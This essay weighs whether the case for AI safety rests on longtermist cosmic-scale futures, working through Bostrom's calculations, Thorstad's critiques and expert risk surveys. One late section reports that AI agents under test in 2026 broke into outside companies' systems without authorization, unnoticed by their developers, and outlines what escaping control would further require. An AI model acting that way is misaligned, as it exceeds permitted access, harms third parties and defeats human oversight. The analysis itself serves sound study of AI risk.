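# Whether the case for AI safety depends on cosmic-scale futures

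## Four questions about what the case for AI safety needs

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, especially catastrophes. Its advocates offer two reasons for it, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that an AI system that escaped human control could kill people who are alive today. The second is that a catastrophe this century could prevent all the lives still to come, which might outnumber the present population many times over if humanity or its successors settle space, perhaps as minds that run on computers.

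In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger Scott Alexander told readers under about fifty that unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended) "might kill you and everyone you know". Critics doubt that the danger to living people is the field's real concern. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay in Current Affairs, that the "potential" longtermists want to protect involves colonizing the universe and creating a vast population of conscious beings inside computer simulations. Dave Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, adds that the focus on extinction "serves as cover for ignoring non-existential risks", such as racism and wealth inequality.

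The two sides often argue about different claims because "the case for AI safety" can mean several things. Some of these claims depend more on the far future than others.

### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, included both in his definition. A disaster that kills a great many people therefore does not qualify if humanity recovers, even after many millennia. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, cites two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for any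 event that kills at least 5 billion people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's definition for putting mass suffering in a lesser category if the species survives.

An existential catastrophe could also happen without killing anyone, for example if a regime used AI to make bad values permanent. So someone who warns of existential risk from AI isn't necessarily claiming that it will kill people alive today.

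Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A government that pays extra to seal nuclear waste for the sake of people five thousand years from now acts on a longtermist reason. Strong longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is the overriding priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) claim more precisely that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. "The far future" here means everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now.

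The remaining two terms come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, here meaning people who already exist. On an impersonal view, additional good lives make the world better, whoever lives them. Suppose everyone alive became sterile tomorrow, did not much mind, and lived contentedly to old age. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would see little wrong with humanity ending this way, while someone who holds the impersonal view would see an immense loss.

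Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) makes the classic argument for the person-affecting view. Utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible. Narveson read this to mean that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, which does not imply a duty to bring more happy people into existence.

### Four conclusions under one name

Someone who says that the case for AI safety is strong may be asserting any of these:

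1. AI risk warrants serious public action, in the form of spending and regulation.
2. AI risk deserves the next charitable dollar, ahead of malaria, farm animals and every other cause.
3. Developers should delay advanced AI, even at high cost.
4. Particular kinds of safety work should come before other kinds.

Public action is the easiest to justify, because governments already spend money to reduce small risks of death. Shulman and Thornley distinguish two reasons why a catastrophe would be bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could end civilization or permanently cripple it, so that later generations never live. They argue that the deaths alone warrant far more action than governments now take, even if future generations do not matter.

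Showing that AI safety should get the next charitable dollar is harder, because it has to be better than every other use of the money. Alexander gave an example in which the answer depends on the far future. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a donor who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A donor who also counts the generations who would never be born should strongly prefer trying to prevent the war. Alexander admitted that he had to contrive the example to make the two donors disagree, and he doubted that real donors often face such a choice. MacAskill replied that those who count future generations and those who don't might agree for now on what to do, though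 he personally thought not. He added that any such agreement was fragile and could end as the field received more money or the evidence changed.

Much of the harm from delaying AI falls on people alive today. A pause postpones whatever good AI would bring, and some people might die waiting for a cure that it would have helped to find. So a person who cares only about the present generation may favor faster development. MacAskill feared that people who learn how much AI could do for them, and who think the risk is small compared with the benefits, might become accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

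People who agree on everything above still disagree about which kinds of work to choose. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization after a disaster. They call such measures pure longtermist goods because they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive now. MacAskill's example is a future in which engineers make AI do what its operators intend, and the operators then use it to lock in bad values. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value could be lost that way. Someone who cares only about surviving the next thirty years has no strong reason to pay for a refuge, and may rank the danger of bad values well below the danger of death.

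### The arithmetic

Most arguments for any of the four conclusions have the same skeleton:

*value of a safety measure = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × size of the loss*

One then compares the value with the cost, which includes money and, if the measure is a delay, the benefits that people forgo. The formula uses the reduction in probability, not the probability itself. A 10% chance of catastrophe that nobody can lower gives no reason to spend anything, so an advocate who has shown that the danger is high must still show that it can be reduced.

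An invented case shows how the size of the loss affects the other questions. A program to test AI systems before release would cost $1 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. A donor compares the program with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, according to the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. A government compares it with its other safety spending, where it will pay up to, say, $10 million to prevent one death. The loss is either the 8 billion people now alive or 100 trillion lives, a figure Greaves and MacAskill give for a humanity that never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that would make the program worth its price.

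| Lives at stake | For the donor, at $4,000 a life | For the government, at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

Now suppose that the program would lower the risk by one in a million. Among people now alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, eighty times what the government requires. Even if the government counted only its own 330 million citizens, the program would save about three times the required number. The donor would do better to buy bednets, which would save 250,000 people for the same money. But if the donor counts the 100 trillion, the program would save 100 million lives in expectation, 400 times as many as the bednets.

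On these numbers, the case for public action holds without counting future generations, but the case for ranking the program above bednets as a charity depends on them. If the program lowered the risk by one in ten thousand, however, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation and outrank bednets even if we counted no one yet to be born. So whether a conclusion depends on the far future is partly an empirical question about how much a given sum can reduce the risk.

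The bottom right-hand cell of the table shows the effect of a very large loss term. A government that took the 100 trillion at face value would have to pay $1 billion for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk that nobody could detect, and then do the same for the next such reduction. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" in this way. Someone who uses it to argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes ends up arguing that they should impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend the large numbers, concede that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

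### Who counts

There are two large groups between the people now alive and the inhabitants of the galaxy, but people in this debate tend to write as if one had to choose between those two extremes.

The nearer group is the children and grandchildren of people alive today. Anyone who saves for a grandchild already cares about this group. Most of their lives fall in the near future by the cut-off that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, so caring about them doesn't make someone a longtermist. The public also seems to care about them. MacAskill cited message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities as evidence that longtermism appeals to educated people about as much as existential risk does. Of the three messages that did best, one mentioned humanity's long-term future, another warned of threats that "your children or grandchildren" might face, and the third called for a good future for descendants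 a few generations on. The second and third messages give little support to the idea that the public cares about the year 30,000, and none of the three was about AI.

After the grandchildren, the next group is all the later generations on Earth. The 100 trillion lives in the example are 12,500 times the present population, and they require neither space settlement nor digital minds. A skeptic who dismisses space settlement as science fiction still has to say how much these people matter. Space settlers and digital minds are a further group, who number up to 10^45 in the largest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate.

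Extending concern outward from one group to the next takes more than generosity, because a strict person-affecting view stops the expansion at an early step. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Derek Parfit compared two social policies. One makes life slightly better for three generations and much worse for several later ones. The other avoids the decline. But a policy also changes who marries whom and when couples conceive, so after a few generations the two policies lead to entirely different people. Those who live through the decline cannot complain that they would have been better off under the other policy, because they would never have existed. The policy that causes the decline therefore harms no one, and a strict person-affecting principle gives the further future no weight, which Parfit found indefensible.

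One repair is to compare the people who would live later under each policy, and to object to the policy under which they fare worse. Parfit thought this looked like a cheat, though he granted that it gives good advice when the same number of people would live either way. It does not help with extinction, because one side of the comparison then has no people. Someone who adopts the repair can care a great deal about AI that would leave future generations poor or unfree, and still see no loss to the unborn if AI kills everyone first. Counting that loss requires something closer to the impersonal view.

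### Justification and motive

A justification is a consideration that supports a conclusion, while a motive is whatever moves a particular person to assert it. For example, a landlord may fit smoke alarms only to lower the insurance premium, but the alarms will still wake the tenants if there is a fire.

Alexander prefers to talk to non-philosophers about the danger to their lives, because they can weigh it without first accepting disputed philosophy. He added that philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so. MacAskill was nervous about any plan that did not promote what the people behind it fundamentally believed. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger receded, he argued, people who had joined out of fear for their lives would gradually leave, while longtermists would look for the next-best way to protect the future.

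Critics can read an exchange like this as a motte-and-bailey, in which advocates defend a modest claim when challenged and otherwise rely on a bolder one. Even if some advocates do this, it does not settle whether AI endangers people alive today or whether a given program is worth $1 billion. Karpf objects instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from inequality and racism, which would apply even if every advocate were sincere.

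Motives sometimes matter. Many of the probabilities in this field are personal judgments that outsiders cannot check, so a reader who must trust them may fairly ask what else the estimator wants. Motives also help predict what people will do when their reasons favor different actions. A funder who hopes humanity will settle the galaxy and a funder who wants to live to old age may both pay for the same alignment research this year, and later disagree about whether to build a refuge from catastrophe.

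## How cosmic numbers enter the argument

The best-known version of the cosmic argument is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins as a case for settling space quickly. Bostrom observed that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy, which an advanced civilization could use to support people whose lives are worth living. Each year of delay therefore means fewer such lives, and he set out to estimate how many.

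### From stars to lives

Bostrom confined himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and took it to contain about 10^13 stars. He borrowed an estimate that a civilization with advanced nanotechnology could get 10^42 computer operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, and he thought that simulating the brain's surroundings would add little. The rest is multiplication and division:

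*10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 operations per second for each mind = 10^38 minds at a time*

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that software can have a mind, Bostrom added an estimate with biological bodies only. With an average of ten billion people per star, 10^23 people would be alive at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He relied only on the figures being huge, not on their exact values.

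The absence of these possible future lives counts as a moral loss only if additional good lives make the world better, one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are happy too, and a life in the distant future counts about as much as one now. Bostrom thought the last two assumptions could be loosened somewhat without changing the result. People who hold a person-affecting view reject the first.

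### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by "over 10 million years". By the same reasoning, an invention that brought settlement forward by one second would create 10^29 lives, which no ordinary charity could match. Extinction would still be far worse than delay because it would eliminate the entire future, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last only years or decades out of the billions of years that galaxies last.

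He did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of *D* years loses the fraction *D/T* of that value, and cutting the risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when *D = T/100*. If *T* is a billion years, *D* is 10 million, and a longer future gives a larger figure. Under the same assumptions, a ten-year pause in AI development would make up for the value it loses if it lowered the risk by one in 100 million.

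The number of lives at stake doesn't affect this calculation, because delay and extinction both remove a share of the same total, whether the galaxies would hold 10^38 minds or 10^23 bodies. The result does depend on how long the future would last. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a century of delay.

The phrase "astronomical waste" first meant the value lost through delay, but has since come to mean the value lost through extinction. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Astronomical waste*, suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" instead.

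Bostrom addressed his conclusion to "standard utilitarians", who should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". On the person-affecting view, he considered two cases. If nobody then alive would survive to share in the wealth of the galaxies, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He thought this loss was comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it was very important but not the only thing that mattered. If some of those people might survive long enough to share in that wealth, they would have an enormous personal stake in it. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. But they would also need the technology to arrive before they died of old age, so speed would regain some of its value. Bostrom returned to this conflict between speed and safety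 in a 2026 paper.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) used totals of this kind to value very small reductions in risk. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, there is room for 10^16 lives of normal length. Space settlement raises the total to at least 10^34 years of biological life, and minds that run on computers raise it to 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

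He wrote that even on the Earth-only figure, cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10^-8 × 10^16). For the largest figure, he assumed only a 1% chance that it was correct and a cut of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He valued that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs give 10^30, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error does not weaken his argument, which depends little on the exact numbers.

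Suppose a safety project lowers the chance of human extinction by Bostrom's smaller amount, one in 100 million. The table shows the project's value under three ways of counting the people at stake. It also shows what reduction in risk would be worth as much as saving a billion people for certain.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by the project | Reduction in risk worth a billion certain rescues |
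|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 80 | 12.5 percentage points |
| 10^16 (Earth only) | 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^50 (a 1% chance of 10^52) | 10^42 | 1 in 10^41 |

A donor who can save a life with bednets for $4,000 should pay up to $320,000 for the project if only people alive today count, and up to $400 billion if the 10^16 future lives count. With the figure in the bottom row, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any cost.

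Bostrom hedged this more than his critics tend to report. He assumed that lives add up in value, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate when people act "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and called this a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends. He also thought many other moral views would support reducing the risk, though they might give it a lower priority, including the view that policy should follow from informed deliberation among the people now alive.

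### The price of very large numbers

Taken literally, the bottom row of the table implies that we should let a billion people die to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 10^41. This is an extreme form of the overshooting that Shulman and Thornley object to. Philosophers call the underlying problem fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every certain good.

The arithmetic also makes ordinary good deeds hard to judge. Bostrom noted that one might argue that saving a billion lives matters less for the people saved than for its indirect effect on existential risk, which could be good or bad. By this calculation, a rescue that raised the risk by more than one part in 10^41 would do more harm than good. Someone who reasons this way cannot know whether saving a billion people is good without first estimating how those people would affect the risk of extinction.

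An obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to say where the cutoff should be. Governments regulate one-in-a-million risks of death, and are right to when millions of people face them. The problem arises when a guessed probability is multiplied by a payoff so large that the guess could be wrong by a factor of a trillion without changing the decision. In an endnote, Bostrom listed extremely small chances among the "important unresolved issues" for theories that add up value, but did not discuss them further.

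An advocate of AI safety can answer that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. That may well be true, but one donor may still be able to reduce that chance by only a tiny amount.

### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad granted the impersonal view and the practice of multiplying probabilities by values, but argued that the multiplication had been done incorrectly. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) began with Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. The journal *Ethics* published a version of the critique a year later as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

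Multiplying 10^16 lives by a one-in-100-million cut in risk gives the right answer only if the people whom the cut saves go on to enjoy the full billion years. But humanity can go extinct in any century. If the risk in each century is *r*, the risk over *N* centuries is

*cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N*

A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, humanity would have to keep *r* below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. On Thorstad's reading, therefore, the reduction in risk that Bostrom presented as minute is colossal, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

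The same reasoning shows why danger in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this one. If the risk stays at *r*, the number of further centuries that humanity can expect is

*(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r*

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives falls sharply if humanity faces a constant risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future centuries is four. With a billion people per century, that gives 4 billion expected future lives, half the number of people alive today. Even at a risk of 0.1% per century, the total is only about 10^12.

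In expectation, a project that cuts this century's risk by one percentage point saves 80 million people now alive. It also makes future lives possible, and how many depends on the risk in later centuries. If ten billion people live in each later century, the expected number of future lives added is 400 million if the later risk is 20% a century, about 100 billion if it is 0.1%, and 10^15 if humanity is sure to last a billion years. In his companion paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to get through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

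Thorstad found that a higher risk doesn't make the work more urgent if the risk stays the same in every century. If a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, and one century of human life has value *v*, then the project is worth *f × v*, however high the risk is. A higher risk means that the project removes more danger, but it also shortens the future that the project protects, and the two effects cancel. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century of human life.

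Thorstad applied the correction to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion program that would lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by a hundredth. If that risk is 2% a century, their method gives a cost of about 12 cents per year of life saved. Adding other dangers, so that the total risk is 20% a century, raises the cost to $50. If the program lowers the risk in this century only, the cost is $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities is $100, so the program goes from hundreds of times more cost-effective than those charities to less cost-effective.

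Thorstad's last correction is that people may not choose to have enough children to reach the populations Bostrom counted, which were the most that the Earth or the galaxy could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

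Even if humanity settles space, the case for spending on survival still depends on a low risk of extinction. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads outward at a tenth of the speed of light, and money spent on survival does more good than global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposed instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill one planet before moving on to the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

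The demographic correction seems to me the least secure of the three, if only because it projects present habits of family life over many centuries. Thorstad acknowledges that the projections may be wrong, and that digital minds built to value expansion might fill the available space in a way humans would not. But defending the large totals by appealing to digital minds means relying on the most speculative lives in the count.

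### A modest chance of lasting safety

All of this changes if the danger is temporary. Many who think that the risk is high now also think that it will fall to a very low level once humanity has learned to manage its new technologies. This is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the danger stays at *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then falls to a lower level *s*. In *High risk, low reward*, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

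*f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·f·v·(1 − s)/s*

The first term covers the dangerous period and never exceeds one century's value. The second covers the safe period and can be very large if *s* and *N* are small. A project that removes a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 16 centuries of human life if the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. (Thorstad writes 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the project is worth a tenth of one century.

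Thorstad doubted that the danger would fall so far or so soon. Some authors expect humanity to grow wiser, but he found little detail about how that would happen. He argued that even if all nations united and acted for everyone, the largest would be looking after at most twenty times as many people as they do now, which is far too small a change. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic mechanism in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad answered that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, when most of it comes from new technology. He added that safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it.

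Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk, an idea he traces to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). This possibility matters a great deal here, but Thorstad said he could not settle the questions it raised in one paper.

His critics start from this point. A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that recur every year, such as nuclear war, from the danger of a transition that humanity goes through once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, the danger may not come back. The post gives a 5% to 10% chance, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgment, that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign AI or space settlement. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on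 the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-permanent safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill humanity before it got there. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only 100.

A modest chance of lasting safety greatly increases the expected number of future lives. With a permanent risk of 20% a century and Bostrom's billion people, the project that cuts the risk by one in 100 million makes possible only 40 future lives, fewer than the 80 living people it saves. If there is a 5% chance that surviving this century leads to lasting safety and the full 10^16 lives, the expected number of future lives rises to 5 million, almost all of it from that 5% chance.

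I think this reply works against anyone who is nearly certain that the danger will never end, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain. A 5% chance is also far larger than one part in 10^41, so relying on it is not yet fanaticism. But the reply adds a premise about history that Bostrom's multiplication seemed not to need. The cosmic argument now depends on a real chance of permanent safety and on a future population somewhere near what the Earth or the galaxy could hold.

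If Thorstad is right that no such prospect exists, the expected benefit in the cosmic argument falls by many orders of magnitude, while the benefit to people now alive barely changes. Their deaths this century would be just as bad even if humanity were going to die out in the next. The $250 billion biological program would still save 1.6 million living people in expectation, at about $156,000 each. That is far more than it costs to save a life with bednets, but far less than the $10 million a government might pay to save one. A person saved from one danger this century may die of another, but even a 20% chance of that reduces the benefit by only a fifth.

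High estimates of risk therefore affect the two arguments differently. A program that removes a tenth of the danger from AI saves ten times as many living people if the danger is 20% than if it is 2%. For someone who counts the far future, the higher estimate strengthens the case for the program only if the danger is temporary.

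## How likely and how soon: what the present-people case rests on

Errors in estimating the probability of catastrophe hardly matter when 10^50 lives are at stake. But if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, overestimating the risk by a factor of a hundred can make wasteful spending look worthwhile.

The present-people case also depends on when extinction would happen. Most people alive in 2026 will have died of something else by 2100, so someone who counts only them would consider extinction in 2100 much less bad than extinction in 2035. Someone who hopes humanity will last a billion years would consider it almost exactly as bad.

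### Who would still be alive

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the expected loss among people now alive is

*8 billion × the sum over future years of (chance that it happens in that year × share of today's people still alive)*

Someone who is 40 in 2026 will be 49 in 2035 and 64 in 2050, and would have to live to 114 to see 2100. Nearly everyone alive today who will still be alive in 2100 is therefore a child or young adult now. The table is based on round assumptions about survival, not official projections, and on the assumption that each victim loses 40 years of life if the catastrophe happens in 2035, 30 if it happens in 2050, and 10 if it happens in 2100.

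| Date of catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Deaths among them | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 95% | 7.6 billion | about 300 billion |
| 2050 | 80% | 6.4 billion | about 190 billion |
| 2100 | 15% | 1.2 billion | 12 billion |

On these assumptions, moving the catastrophe from 2035 to 2100 cuts deaths among people alive in 2026 by a factor of six and their lost years of life by a factor of 25. The later catastrophe would also kill billions of people born after 2026, many of them the children and grandchildren of people alive today. If they are counted, the number of deaths does not fall in this way. But a danger 70 years away leaves more time for other people to work on it, which weakens the case for spending heavily now.

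### What the experts were asked

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 2025) reports the group's 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

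AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 replies. The median answer to the same question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median that far.

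This question has two defects for the present-people case. It sets no deadline, so a researcher who expects extinction in 2300 can give the same answer as one who expects it in 2035. It also includes permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more useful question: how likely is AI to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years? *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

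| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

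All the estimates in the table are medians. The two 10% figures describe different dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives a third 10% figure, reporting that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. A million deaths would be terrible, but extinction would kill about eight thousand times as many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the disagreement among experts without settling on one number.

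We can use the institute's dates to estimate the risk to people alive today. In the rapid scenario, one percentage point of the risk falls before 2030, four between 2030 and 2050, and five between 2050 and 2100. Even if every catastrophe came at the end of its period, the average person alive today would have about a 4.9% chance of living to see one (1 × 95% + 4 × 80% + 5 × 15%). In the slow scenario, the chance is about 1%. Since the catastrophe might kill only a tenth of humanity, the chance of dying in it could be as low as 0.5% in the rapid scenario and 0.1% in the slow one.

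### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in wording can change these answers a lot. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the form of the question.

Dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Portfolio reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked what year it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even wider gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 survey. If the danger arrives with machines of this kind,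 most people now alive would be exposed to it on the earlier date but not on the later one.

Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with small changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI. Researchers also choose whether to answer surveys, and nine in ten of those AI Impacts contacted did not respond. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

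Repetition can make the 10% figure look better supported than it is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk thought the models were probably repeating what people had written, including earlier surveys. The models' agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence.

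The writer Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded from the spread in the December 2024 survey that the field "can't agree on anything". A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. But disagreement does not leave a decision-maker with nothing to go on. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the right figure is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The probability to act on is then about 1%, because

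*0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%*

A person can therefore think the skeptics are very probably right and still arrive at a risk estimate a hundred times larger than theirs. This works only if there is good reason to give the higher figure a 10% weight, and the fact that many people repeat it is not a good reason.

Some of the disagreement may be about when the harm will come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that people worried about AI and skeptics differed by about 20 percentage points in their forecasts of existential catastrophe. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the median forecasts were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Someone who counts only people alive today could take great comfort from skeptics who expect the harm to come later, but a longtermist could take little.

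### What the incidents of 2026 add

During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems without authorization, according to disclosures by OpenAI and other developers and a report by the evaluation group METR. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg column, recounts both. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time what their agents were doing. The latest of the surveys above closed on 10 June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at the end of July, so the surveys do not reflect this.

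The incidents show that oversight can fail in practice, not only in thought experiments, and that it can do so at a leading developer, in a setting built for testing. But to get from a break-in to causing extinction, the agents would also have to keep their freedom once people noticed, gain control of resources outside computers, and do harm on a scale that nobody could stop.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they were if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. If they were twice as likely, Bayes' rule doubles the odds, so an estimate of 10% rises to about 18%, 1% to about 2%, and 0.01% to about 0.02%. A skeptic may reply that careless testing of any powerful software would produce incidents like these, which would make them about equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, so the estimate should barely change.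 Either way, someone must already have an estimate for the evidence to update.

### The case for a low estimate

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. A new method must first become a useful product, and then people and institutions must reorganize their work around it. This process is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and power companies. They also distinguished intelligence from power. A very capable system can do great harm only if people give it access and authority, and people can limit both with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They considered catastrophe from an AI pursuing the wrong goal speculative, and recommended making society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

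If they are right, the present-people case is weaker. A catastrophe is less likely, because people have many chances to correct mistakes, and any catastrophe would come decades later.

Their argument is weakest where AI companies use their own systems to build better ones, because the companies can do this without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The academics were more doubtful than the researchers at AI companies that growth would become explosive.

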